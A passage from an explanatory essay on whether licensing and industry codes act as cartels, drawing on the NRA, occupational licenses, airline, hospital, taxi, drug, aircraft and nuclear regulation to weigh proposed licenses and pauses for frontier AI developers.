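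The first code, for cotton textiles, mixed public and private aims. It stopped mills from employing children under sixteen. It also forbade mills to run their machines for more than two 40-hour shifts a week, which limited output and kept a company with better machines from running them around the clock. The steel code banned new blast furnaces until existing ones could no longer meet demand. Other codes made companies file their prices with the industry's committee or forbade sales below cost.

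The act even let Roosevelt require every company in an industry to hold a license if he found destructive price or wage cutting. He never used this power, which expired after a year.

Industrial production rose by more than half between March and July 1933, then lost about half of that gain by November. Manufacturers had hurried to build up stocks before the codes raised their costs, so these figures do not show that the codes caused the fall. Evidence from single industries is more informative. *Cementing the Case for Collusion under the National Recovery Administration* (Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2013) studied individual cement plants. Before the code, a plant charged less if its nearest neighbor had low costs, as one would expect of competitors, but this relationship disappeared under the code.

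Economists disagree about the effect on the whole economy. Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian's *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (2004) uses a mathematical model in which cartels and high wages explain about 60 percent of the gap between actual output and its earlier trend. Gauti Eggertsson's *Was the New Deal Contractionary?* (2012) reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that with interest rates near zero, the expectation of higher prices encouraged people to spend. That defense depends on the conditions of a depression and would not apply to AI companies in a boom.

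Many of the cartels were weak. Barbara Alexander's *Failed Cooperation in Heterogeneous Industries under the National Recovery Administration* (1997) argues that cartels were harder to maintain where companies' costs differed widely, because a low-cost producer gained most from undercutting the others. Small firms complained that large ones had written the codes, and a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow largely agreed with them in 1934. That year a New Jersey tailor, Jacob Maged, went to jail for charging 35 cents to press a suit when the state's version of the code required 40.

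The Supreme Court ended the system on May 27, 1935, in a case about the Schechter brothers' poultry business in Brooklyn. The justices held unanimously that Congress had given away its power to make laws without setting adequate standards, and had exceeded its authority by regulating local business. The act was due to expire three weeks later, but Roosevelt had asked Congress to extend it.

### Telling a safety limit from a cartel

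The codes had government approval, and the people who drafted them were forbidden to promote monopoly, but neither safeguard protected buyers much when the industry wrote the rules and ran the committees. For AI, it therefore matters who chooses the measure of capability and who decides when a limit applies, as well as who signs the order. A regulator that relied on the leading labs for both decisions might unknowingly approve an agreement among them.

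A limit's effect on challengers also depends on whether it restricts the speed of progress or the level anyone may reach. Suppose a leader's model scores 100 on some test and a challenger's scores 80. The leader is allowed to gain 10 points a year. The challenger could gain 20 if its speed were not limited.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 110 | 120 |
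| Challenger, also held to 10 points a year | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Challenger, limited only by the leader's level | 80 | 100 | 120 |

If officials limit every company to the same yearly gain, they preserve the leader's advantage for as long as the limit lasts. A common ceiling lets the challenger catch up and still stops a reckless company from exceeding the level officials consider safe. If the challenger's safeguards are worse than the leader's, officials can require better ones without halting its progress. The SAFE draft's power to limit growth could either preserve the leader's advantage or let challengers catch up, depending on which companies officials applied it to.

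Foreign competition would make a purely American cartel hard to maintain. Just Security cites testimony that foreign models trail American ones by only four to six months, so customers could soon switch if the American labs stopped improving their models. A US ban on foreign models would remove that competition, much as James I's import ban protected the glass monopoly.

A pause in development gives companies no reason to discuss prices or divide up customers. They could keep selling their existing models, and competition could still lower their prices. If a pacing agreement included minimum prices or sales quotas, its members would need to show why safety required them. Even without such terms, companies would save money on research during a pause, so a company might want it to last longer than the danger did.

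Anthropic acknowledged in an essay that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". If the pause had a fixed end date, the companies or the regulator would have to justify any extension with new evidence. A pause that lasts until models are "safe" could continue indefinitely if the companies that profit from it also decide what counts as safe.

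## What have licenses to enter a trade done to prices, entry and quality?

The invented market shows how a license could shut out competitors, but not how often real licenses do so. American governments have licensed opticians, airlines, hospitals and taxis for decades, and economists have measured some of the results.

### Who gains from regulation?

Much of this research tests the Chicago economist George Stigler's claim, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never used the phrase.

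Stigler explained why an industry with political influence usually prefers a barrier to new competitors over a subsidy, which new firms would enter to share. Voters put up with the barrier because each loses too little to bother finding out about it, while the industry gains enough to pay for a campaign.

An industry should therefore have less success when its customers are organized. Stigler found that states with large numbers of livestock were slower to license veterinarians, whose customers were farmers. His other tests on occupations gave weak results. An occupation's size and concentration in cities explained at most a third of the variation in when states licensed it, and usually much less.

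Another Chicago economist, Sam Peltzman, amended the theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). Politicians need consumers' votes as well as the industry's support, so they rarely give the industry everything it wants. In the invented market, raising the price from 20 to 25 gives sellers 375 more and costs buyers 388. Raising it from 55 to 60, the monopoly price, gives sellers 25 more and costs buyers 213. A politician who values the sellers' money somewhat more than the buyers' would allow the first increase but not the second. Peltzman therefore expected regulated prices to fall between the competitive level and the monopoly level.

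Peltzman also accepts that a rule can make people safer and still favor large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer but imposed costs that drove many small banks out of the market.

Carpenter and Moss reject Stigler's view that researchers should deduce a law's purpose from its effects. Nearly every law benefits somebody, they argue, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. They require evidence of an industry's intent and action before they call a rule captured. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this standard "exceptionally demanding" because the public interest is so hard to identify.

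Carpenter and Moss add that an industry can capture a regulator to get weaker rules, which they call corrosive capture. They think this has been the more plausible danger in recent decades. Most of the AI policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had the same worry.

Evidence on licensed trades can show that a license raised prices or kept firms out, but it seldom shows that the firms already in the market planned those effects.

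### Occupations

About one in five employed Americans holds an occupational license. States generally don't limit the number of licenses, so anyone who completes the training and passes the test can enter. But people already in the trade often sit on the boards that apply the rules. In North Carolina, six of the dental board's eight members had to be practicing dentists elected by other dentists. When dentists complained about competitors who whitened teeth at low prices, the board sent dozens of letters ordering the competitors to stop. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not immune from antitrust law, because the state did not actively supervise it.

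*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) used differences in which occupations states license to estimate the effects of licensing. For example, 21 states license dispensing opticians, who supply glasses and contact lenses, and 29 do not. The study compared each occupation with the same occupation in other states and with other occupations in the same state. Moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raised its wages by 15 percent, reduced its employment by 29 percent, and delayed young people's entry by about a year.

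Some of the extra money bought better service. Customers valued licensed work more, which offset 80 percent of the price increase. Higher wages offset only 60 percent of what the required training cost workers. Overall, licensing reduced the combined gain to workers and customers by about 12 percent, and workers bore most of the loss. States may exempt existing workers from new training requirements, which would help explain why those workers often support licensing.

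These estimates assume that a state's decision to license an occupation is unrelated to anything else that affects wages and jobs in that occupation. Kleiner and Soltas admit that they do not entirely know why states differ. Their main results don't apply to doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. When they extrapolate to such occupations, licensing appears to do more good than harm. The model also leaves out harm to anyone other than the worker and the customer.

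Licenses may matter less when customers have other information. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied a large website for hiring home-improvement workers. Customers responded more to a worker's reviews than to whether the site had verified a license. Stricter state requirements were correlated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers. Satisfaction is a poor measure of safety, though, because a customer may give five stars to an electrician whose wiring later starts a fire.

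Early laws on midwives provide much better evidence about safety. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) covers 1900 to 1940, when 22 states began to require licenses in this previously unregulated trade. Early in that period, most women gave birth at home with a single attendant, so the researchers could link the attendant's training to the outcome. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent. If midwives attended 40 percent of births, as one estimate suggests, deaths among their patients fell by about 18 percent.

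Two findings weigh against a general improvement in hygiene as the explanation for this pattern. The laws had no similar connection with deaths from sepsis and tetanus outside childbirth, and maternal deaths had not begun to fall in the year before a law took effect.

Doctors, who competed with midwives for patients, helped shape these laws, and some wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. In California, Washington and Wisconsin, midwives had to graduate from a recognized school and pass the state medical board's examination. Mississippi required neither, and judged applicants on qualities such as cleanliness and character. Despite the doctors' influence, Anderson and colleagues found no sign that licensing reduced the number of professional midwives, though they could not count the untrained women it may have driven out. A license can therefore protect the public even when a competing trade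 has campaigned for it.

Tightening an existing license seems to do less good than introducing a first one. Anderson and colleagues cite a study that found Air Force recruits from states with the strictest dental licensing had no better teeth than other recruits, although there was evidence that strict licensing raised the price of basic dental care.

A license can also open a trade. Kiser (2024) found that home births rose by 20 to 30 percent when states began to license midwives who were not nurses, but found little evidence of any effect on health.

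### Airlines

From 1938 to 1978, an airline that wanted to carry passengers between American states needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board. Although the law set no maximum number of airlines, an applicant had to show that the "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and existing airlines could argue at a hearing that the service was not needed.

The airlines already flying the major routes, known as trunk carriers, received certificates when the system began. By the 1970s mergers had reduced them to eleven. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation* counts 79 airlines that had applied to join them since 1950. The board accepted none, although air travel had grown more than 240-fold since 1938. Smaller airlines entered the industry, but not on the major interstate routes.

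The Civil Aeronautics Board often blocked applications by not acting on them. In 1967 World Airways asked to fly between New York and Los Angeles at a low fare. The board held the application for about six years, then dismissed it because the evidence had become stale. In the early 1970s it also stopped giving new routes to the airlines it had already certified, without announcing a rule. Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, told the Senate in 1975 that the fault lay with "the discretion the agency has and the use of it".

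The board had no power over flights within a single state, so economists could compare fares. In *Is Regulation Necessary?* (1965), Michael Levine showed that airlines flying only within California charged about half as much as the board's airlines did on similar routes elsewhere. Fares from 1975 show the same difference:

| Route | Miles | Who controlled the fare | Approximate fare |
|---|---|---|---|
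| Los Angeles–San Francisco | 338 | California | $19 |
| Chicago–Minneapolis | 339 | Civil Aeronautics Board | $39 |
| Dallas–Houston | 239 | Texas | $14 off-peak, $23 at busy times |
| Las Vegas–Los Angeles | 236 | Civil Aeronautics Board | $29 |

Regulation does not explain the whole difference, because California and Texas also had good flying weather and heavy traffic between a few large cities. The economist Theodore Keeler tried to account for this by estimating what fares on busy interstate routes would have been under lighter regulation. Actual fares were well above his estimates. GAO, Congress's auditing office, judged his methods generally valid and used them for its own estimates for 1969 to 1974.

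State regulation did not guarantee easy entry either. Southwest Airlines won permission from Texas in 1968 but could not begin flying until 1971, because three established airlines fought it in court.

The board's airlines could not compete on price, so they competed with frequent flights and better meals, and flew with nearly half their seats empty. As a result, high fares did not make them especially rich. Much of what passengers overpaid was wasted, as happened with overcharges under some of the crown monopolies.

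Congress voted to end the system in 1978. Many new airlines started, and many of them failed. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston, in *The Evolution of the Airline Industry* (1995), estimated that fares were about 22 percent lower than they would have been under continued regulation. Fares had begun falling long before 1978, so this estimate is more informative than the fall alone. Borenstein and Rose, in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (2014), find little reason to second-guess deregulation, though they recognize concerns about the market power of dominant airlines.

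The rate of fatal airline accidents continued to fall. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, was already responsible for safety and kept its powers. The government could evidently check whether an airline was safe without also deciding whether passengers needed it.

### Hospitals

Certificate-of-need laws apply a similar test to hospitals. A hospital that wants to open, add beds or buy certain equipment must first persuade state officials that the project meets a community need. New York passed the first such law in 1964, and in 1974 Congress passed a law that pressed the other states to follow. Congress repealed its law in the 1980s, but about 35 states still have certificate-of-need laws.

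The original purpose was to control spending. Insurers at the time usually paid hospitals whatever their care cost, so a hospital with empty beds had a reason to fill them. Few states set a fixed limit on the number of hospitals, but officials often calculate how many beds an area needs, and that number works as a local cap.

Existing hospitals can object to an application, ask for a hearing and appeal if they lose. Katie Chubb, a nurse, applied to open a birth center in Augusta, Georgia. The local hospitals opposed it and would not sign the emergency transfer agreement the state required, and the state refused permission. A safety condition that sounds reasonable can give a competitor a veto if the applicant needs the competitor's signature to meet it.

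Defenders of the laws argue that surgeons do better work when a few busy hospitals handle all the difficult cases. Pennsylvania let its law lapse in 1996, which made it possible to test this claim. In *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry* (2010), David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Jonathan Kolstad found that more hospitals began to offer heart surgery and that patients moved toward better surgeons, but that the cost of setting up the new programs roughly canceled out the benefits. These results are evidence against the claim about quality, but they also suggest that the law had not done great damage in heart surgery.

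More recent research finds larger effects on entry. *The Causal Effect of Repealing Certificate-of-Need Laws for Ambulatory Surgical Centers*, by Thomas Stratmann, Markus Bjoerkheim and Christopher Koopman, studied clinics that perform operations without an overnight stay. After states stopped requiring certificates for these clinics, the number per person rose by 44 to 47 percent, and roughly doubled in rural areas. The study found no evidence that hospitals closed as a result, but it did not measure what the clinics charged or how their patients fared. *Certificate of need laws* (2020), a review of 90 studies by Christopher Conover and James Bailey, found mixed results on both questions.

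### Taxis

New York City's taxi medallions show most clearly what a capped license is worth. In 1937, when the Depression had filled the streets with cabs whose drivers could barely earn a living, the city stopped issuing new taxi licenses. Owners could renew or sell the licenses they had, each represented by a medallion, a metal plate on the cab's hood. The number of licenses fell to 11,787 and stayed there until 1996, after which the city sold some more.

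A New York taxi medallion originally cost $10. By 2014 the price had passed $1 million, not including the car. At 5 percent, a buyer would need to earn $50,000 a year from the medallion just to cover interest. The more than 13,000 medallions in use were together worth over $13 billion on paper. A New York Times investigation in 2019 found that reckless lending had inflated the price, so some of this value was not rent.

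The people who owned medallions in 1937 made the largest gains, since later buyers had to pay for the privilege in advance. Gordon Tullock's *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975) describes this problem. The current holders of a privilege may earn no more than an ordinary return, but they would lose a large sum if the government abolished it, so they have to defend it. Sir Robert Mansell was in a similar position after buying out the earlier glass patentees.

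Medallion owners had no formal vote on admitting competitors, but they could lobby and sue. They went to court to stop a plan for green taxis, which would pick up passengers in parts of the city that yellow cabs rarely served, and lost in 2013. By then Uber had arrived, and its drivers did not need medallions. Within a few years the price of a medallion fell below $200,000, and thousands of owners, many of them immigrant drivers, owed more than their medallions were worth.

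The city inspected cabs and licensed drivers under separate rules, which it could have kept without the cap. Scott Wallsten's *The Competitive Effects of the Sharing Economy* (2015) found that complaints per taxi trip in New York fell as Uber grew. This correlation is consistent with competition improving service but does not prove it. The best argument for the cap was that each extra cab slows everyone else's traffic. In 2018 the city limited the number of app-based cars too, partly for this reason.

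### A test of competence or a test of need

| License | Were numbers capped? | Did incumbents or rivals have a voice? | Entry and prices | Quality or safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations on which states disagree | No | Often, through licensing boards | 29 percent fewer workers, 15 percent higher wages | Some improvement, worth less than its cost |
| Midwives, 1900–1940 | No | Doctors pressed for the laws and gave some of the examinations | No clear fall in professional midwives; prices not measured | 7 to 8 percent fewer deaths among mothers |
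| Trunk airlines | In practice | Yes, at hearings | No new trunk carrier; fares up to twice as high as on similar routes within a state | No loss of safety after the controls ended |
| Hospitals | Often, by estimates of local need | Yes, through objections and appeals | Fewer surgical clinics; mixed results on spending | No consistent gain |
| New York taxis | Yes | Through lobbying and lawsuits | Medallions worth up to $1 million | No test of quality; possibly less traffic |

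Airline and hospital licenses depended on whether the market needed another supplier. They kept competitors out, with little evidence that they improved quality. Existing firms are bound to have a view on whether another is needed, and they usually have the best figures. The clearest gain in safety came from licenses that required midwives to be competent. Their customers could hardly judge competence for themselves, and mistakes were often fatal.

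A handful of trades cannot prove a general rule, and economists may prefer to study licenses that already look suspicious. Caps and a say for incumbents also tended to occur together, so it is hard to tell which did more harm. The evidence does not support Stigler's claim in its strongest form either. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture, which leaves the public worse off, is far less common than weak capture, and the midwife laws are consistent with that.

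### How far this applies to AI

The airline case is the closest to AI in structure, with about a dozen large companies, one federal regulator and high costs of entry. A license that tested only whether a model was dangerous would avoid the board's worst feature. The July version of the FRONTIER Act might not, because its auditors would weigh a model's expected benefits against its risks. An established developer could argue that a newcomer's model offers no benefit that existing models don't already provide, much as the trunk carriers told the board.

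Stigler conjectured that industries with few firms can spend more on lobbying for favorable laws. This would apply to the leading AI developers, since there are few of them. But he found that states were less likely to license occupations whose members worked mainly for businesses, which have a reason to resist higher costs. Many of the developers' customers are large companies, and they could oppose a license that made AI more expensive.

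The 12 percent loss that Kleiner and Soltas found is a poor guide to whether an AI license would be worthwhile, because it leaves out harm to third parties. Suppose an AI license destroyed $12 billion a year, which is 12 percent of a $100 billion surplus. It would still break even if it reduced the yearly chance of a $1.2 trillion disaster by one percentage point. Studies of opticians and taxis cannot show whether any license could reduce the risk by that much.

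It would also be much harder to tell whether an AI license had worked. Anderson and colleagues could detect a 7 percent fall in maternal deaths because about 650 mothers died for every 100,000 births and states adopted licensing at different times. An AI catastrophe may never happen, with or without a license. If none occurred in the first ten years of licensing, supporters could credit the license and opponents could conclude that it was unnecessary.

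## What happened when governments licensed drugs, aircraft and reactors?

People who propose AI licenses usually model them on agencies that judge whether a dangerous product is safe before anyone may sell it, rather than on the licensing of opticians or taxis. *Certified Safe* (2024), for example, bases a detailed scheme for AI on the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, and also counts the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a success. Opponents can point to nuclear power, where American companies have started very few reactors since the 1970s.

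A licensing agency can fail by protecting established firms from newcomers, by being too lenient with the firms it oversees, or by blocking almost everyone. A remedy for one failure can make another worse. Extra tests, for example, leave less room for leniency but may be too expensive for a small firm.

| | Drugs | Airliners | Nuclear reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials approve | Each new drug, for stated uses | The design, the factory's methods and each finished plane | The design, the site, construction and operation |
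| Whose evidence they use | The company's trials | The manufacturer's tests, which its own employees often check on the FAA's behalf | The applicant's tests and calculations, which agency staff check |
| How long it takes | Usually 10 to 12 months, after years of trials | Five years for the Boeing 737 MAX | Four years for the licenses at Vogtle, in Georgia |
| Who pays | The applicant, through fees and the cost of trials | Taxpayers fund the FAA; the manufacturer pays for its tests and its delegated staff | The applicant, by the hour |
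| Who can appeal | The applicant, after a formal refusal | Anyone with a substantial interest in an FAA order | The applicant, and members of the public who took part in the hearing |

### Drugs and medical devices

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

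Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it for the United States. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas describe the main changes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. A company now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and had to submit a plan before testing it on people. If the FDA did not respond to an application, the drug was no longer approved by default.

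Federal regulations still give the FDA 180 days to review an application, starting 60 days after the agency receives it (eCFR). In practice, a review takes 10 to 12 months (McGovern, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, 2026). A court ruled in 2006 that the FDA must either act within 180 days or get the applicant to agree to a longer review, and the government chose not to appeal (BioCentury, *FDA to withdraw Omnitrope appeal notice*, 2006). But an applicant that insists on the deadline may only be refused sooner.

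Drugmakers' right to appeal is also limited in practice. A company can ask for a hearing before the FDA refuses its drug, and the D.C. Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, confirmed that judges can review a formal refusal. But the FDA often sends a "complete response letter" instead, which explains why it will not approve the application as it stands. When the drugmaker Nostrum sued over such a letter, the court said it could not hear the case because the letter was not a final rejection, according to Patsnap Synapse's *DC appeals court quashes Nostrum's suit against FDA*.

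Economists still disagree about what the 1962 law did to innovation. Companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (compounds nobody had sold before) in the five years to 1961, 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. The FDA at first said that only unimportant drugs had disappeared. Grabowski and colleagues find little support for this, because new drugs' share of total sales also fell, from 20 percent to 5.5 percent.

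Other causes could have contributed to the fall in new drugs after 1962. Researchers may have used up the easiest discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies, and better science was making safety tests more expensive anyway. In a 1973 study, Sam Peltzman predicted the number of new drugs from earlier trends in demand and attributed the entire shortfall to the law. Grabowski and colleagues object that this method also attributes to the law the effects of anything else that changed after 1962.

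Britain provides a comparison for the decline in American drug discoveries, because it began reviewing new drugs' safety in 1963 but did not require formal proof that they worked until 1971. British companies' discoveries also declined during the 1960s, so American law probably did not cause the whole American decline. The comparison is imperfect because British companies developed many of their drugs partly for the American market and so faced some of the same costs.

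Peltzman concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. The institute also reports Casey Mulligan's newer estimate that a half-year delay in approving COVID-19 vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars. However, *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals* (Hemphill and Sampat, 2025) recounts that the FDA applied the new standard to drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 and took those that failed off the market. Established drugs got no permanent exemption like the one Parliament gave Mansell's glass patent.

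The law hurt small companies most. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990), which also used Britain as the comparison, found "devastating reductions" in the research productivity of smaller American firms. The largest lost little productivity and seem to have gained overall, because weaker competition increased their sales.

Stigler's followers would take this as evidence of capture. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) uses a mathematical model to show that the same pattern can arise without it. The regulator in the model treats all companies alike but cannot easily undo a bad approval, so it keeps collecting evidence until waiting is no longer worthwhile. It already knows a good deal about a company that applies often, so it can decide sooner, even if that company's safety record is somewhat below average. Once the first drug for a disease is approved, patients press less for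 another, so the next one waits longer even if it is better. A large company can also survive a delay that would ruin a start-up.

Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) tested these ideas in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, using 766 drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2000. Familiarity and early entry explained as much as 70 percent of large firms' advantage in approval times. The study found no consistent effect from signs of political influence, such as lobbying budgets, but lobbying budgets are a rough measure, and full company data existed for only 538 drugs. Carpenter and colleagues also cite research by Mary Olson suggesting that the advantage had disappeared by the late 1990s, so it may not be permanent.

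Medical devices show the opposite pattern. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34 percent) longer than those that followed. The technology's novelty made little difference. Approval was much faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines, which suggests that the first applicants waited longer because officials were still working out what to ask for. Small firms were less likely to be first, perhaps because they could not afford the wait.

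Lighter rules can help such firms. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) studied device types for which the FDA had relaxed its requirements. More firms entered, prices fell for procedures using the devices, and innovation grew most among small and inexperienced firms. But officials already understood the risks of these established device types. For newer devices, tests can be worthwhile. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared the United States with Europe and found signs that doctors learned useful things about the products because of the stricter American requirements.

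Fees are a smaller obstacle than trials. An application with clinical data costs $4,600,753 in fiscal 2027, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, though drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt. The agency waives the fee for a company's first application if the company and its affiliates have fewer than 500 employees (FDA's *I own a small pharmaceutical business*). But Hemphill and Sampat cite estimates that each approved drug costs more than $1.5 billion to develop, including spending on failed drugs, so the waiver saves about 0.3 percent of the total.

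Requiring every applicant to repeat the same tests gave established drugs a further advantage. By the late 1970s patents were expiring on drugs approved after 1962, but a company that wanted to sell a copy had to run its own clinical trials. More than 100 of these drugs reportedly had no competitor even after their patents expired. In 1984 Congress let the maker of a copy rely on the original trials if it could show that the body absorbed both versions equally well. The same law lets the original company delay approval of a copy for up to 30 months by filing a patent lawsuit, even if the patent later proves invalid.

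Drug approval has therefore protected established firms, though in most cases there is no clear evidence that they planned it. The FDA has also sometimes been lenient. In 2021 it approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm although none of its outside advisers had voted in favor, and a congressional investigation later criticized how closely FDA staff had worked with the company.

An FDA program announced in June 2025 brought back a more personal kind of favor. The agency awarded 22 vouchers for drugs that served "national priorities", each promising a decision within one or two months. McGovern reports concern that the agency was favoring companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as lower prices. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the program, though the health department denied this. The voucher drugs still had to meet the usual standards, but a ten-month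 head start can be worth a great deal.

### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

Before the FAA certifies an airliner, it agrees with the manufacturer on which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one. The manufacturer then runs the tests. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check all the results, so for decades it has authorized some of the manufacturers' own employees to make findings on its behalf. A 2005 rule let the FAA delegate this work to a unit inside the company, and the company chose the unit's members. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45.

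These employees had to decide for the public whether Boeing's product was safe, while Boeing paid them and could affect their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

Boeing was then finishing the 737 MAX, which would compete with a more efficient Airbus. It had applied in 2012 to certify the plane as an amended version of the original 737 from 1967, so many older rules still applied. A new manufacturer would have had to meet current standards for the whole plane. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators, which gave it a reason to present every change as small.

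One of the changes was MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without the pilot's command. During development, Boeing made it about four times as powerful and allowed a single faulty sensor to set it off. A faulty sensor did so on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. An international team of regulators found that the FAA had not evaluated MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, as a complete system. The House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld the result of a simulator test in which one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to react to the software, a delay the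 pilot considered catastrophic.

Delegation explains only part of the FAA's failure with the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China and the European Union grounded it before the United States did.

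The FAA was too lenient, and there is some evidence of capture. The House committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. Industry had also lobbied for more delegation, and Congress expanded it in a law that President Trump signed 24 days before the Lion Air crash.

In December 2020 Congress partly reversed course. It required the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the agency's behalf, created penalties for managers who pressure those employees, and made manufacturers disclose more about critical software. It also set a two-year deadline after which new airliners would need a modern system of cockpit alerts. Boeing missed the deadline for two more versions of the MAX, and Congress exempted them.

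The reforms did not prevent another failure. In January 2024 a panel blew off a new MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision and called the FAA's oversight ineffective. The FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month. In September 2025 it again let Boeing's employees issue the final safety certificates for some planes, a power it had taken back in 2019, and in October it raised the production limit to 42. The FAA still delegates certification work because it cannot do it all itself.

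Even with these failures, flying is extremely safe. *Certified Safe* credits the FAA's process with keeping deaths in American commercial aviation to two since 2010, over more than ten million flights a year. That count is out of date because a collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, though the causes lay in air traffic, not the airliner's design. It also leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in crashes of a model the FAA had certified.

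Certification has probably done less to keep out competitors than the cost of developing an airliner, which can exceed $10 billion. Regulators certified a new jet from the Canadian company Bombardier in 2015 and 2016, but the project had nearly bankrupted the company. Boeing then brought a trade complaint, and Bombardier gave Airbus control of the program for a token sum.

### Nuclear power

Until 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that it could not do both, and Congress split the commission up. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, while an agency that later became part of the Energy Department took over promotion.

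The separation did not change the regulators' habits immediately. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the new agency still sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. In 2001 the agency let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection by several weeks. When workers inspected the reactor, they found that acid had eaten through its steel lid in one place, leaving only the thin inner lining. The agency's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay.

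With new reactors, the problem seemed to be the opposite. The commission, which opened in January 1975, finished licensing dozens of plants whose owners had applied to its predecessor. But among reactors whose builders first applied after it opened, none supplied commercial power until Vogtle's third unit did in 2023.

Researchers disagree about how much of this gap licensing explains. Critics of the regulator argue that it changed its requirements while plants were under construction, forcing builders to redo finished work as interest on their loans mounted. Charles Komanoff's *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) attributed much of the rise in costs during the 1970s to stricter safety standards.

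Demand for reactors had also fallen. Utilities had ordered them because they expected electricity use to keep growing by about 7 percent a year. Growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities eventually canceled more than 100 reactors, many of them before Three Mile Island.

Construction was also badly managed. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, caused over half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. Some of the supervision may itself have been a response to regulation, so these figures do not fully separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management.

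The best evidence that licensing was not the only barrier is that companies got licenses and then did not build. Between 2012 and 2018 the commission licensed 14 large reactors. Only the two at Vogtle have been finished, about seven years late and for roughly $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. The owners of two others, in South Carolina, abandoned them after spending about $9 billion. Cheap natural gas made most of the rest unattractive.

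Newcomers with unfamiliar designs have a stronger complaint. The commission wrote its detailed rules for reactors cooled by ordinary water, and it bills applicants for its employees' time, so applicants pay for the hours officials spend learning about their technology. NuScale, which designed a small water-cooled reactor, said it had spent more than $500 million preparing its application. The commission took about six years to certify the design. NuScale's first customers still canceled their project in 2023 because the expected price of power had risen.

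Since 2024 the government has tried to speed up reactor licensing. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. As a result of the act, the commission also cut its hourly fee for developers of advanced reactors by about half. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. The next month he dismissed one of the commissioners. By December 2025 the commission's staff had completed the safety review of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, well ahead of the original schedule.

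Another order let the Energy Department authorize some test reactors itself. The department now both promotes nuclear power and judges the safety of those reactors, an arrangement Congress ended in 1974. A regulator that has been too slow can become too lenient if its political superiors demand approvals and can fire officials who resist.

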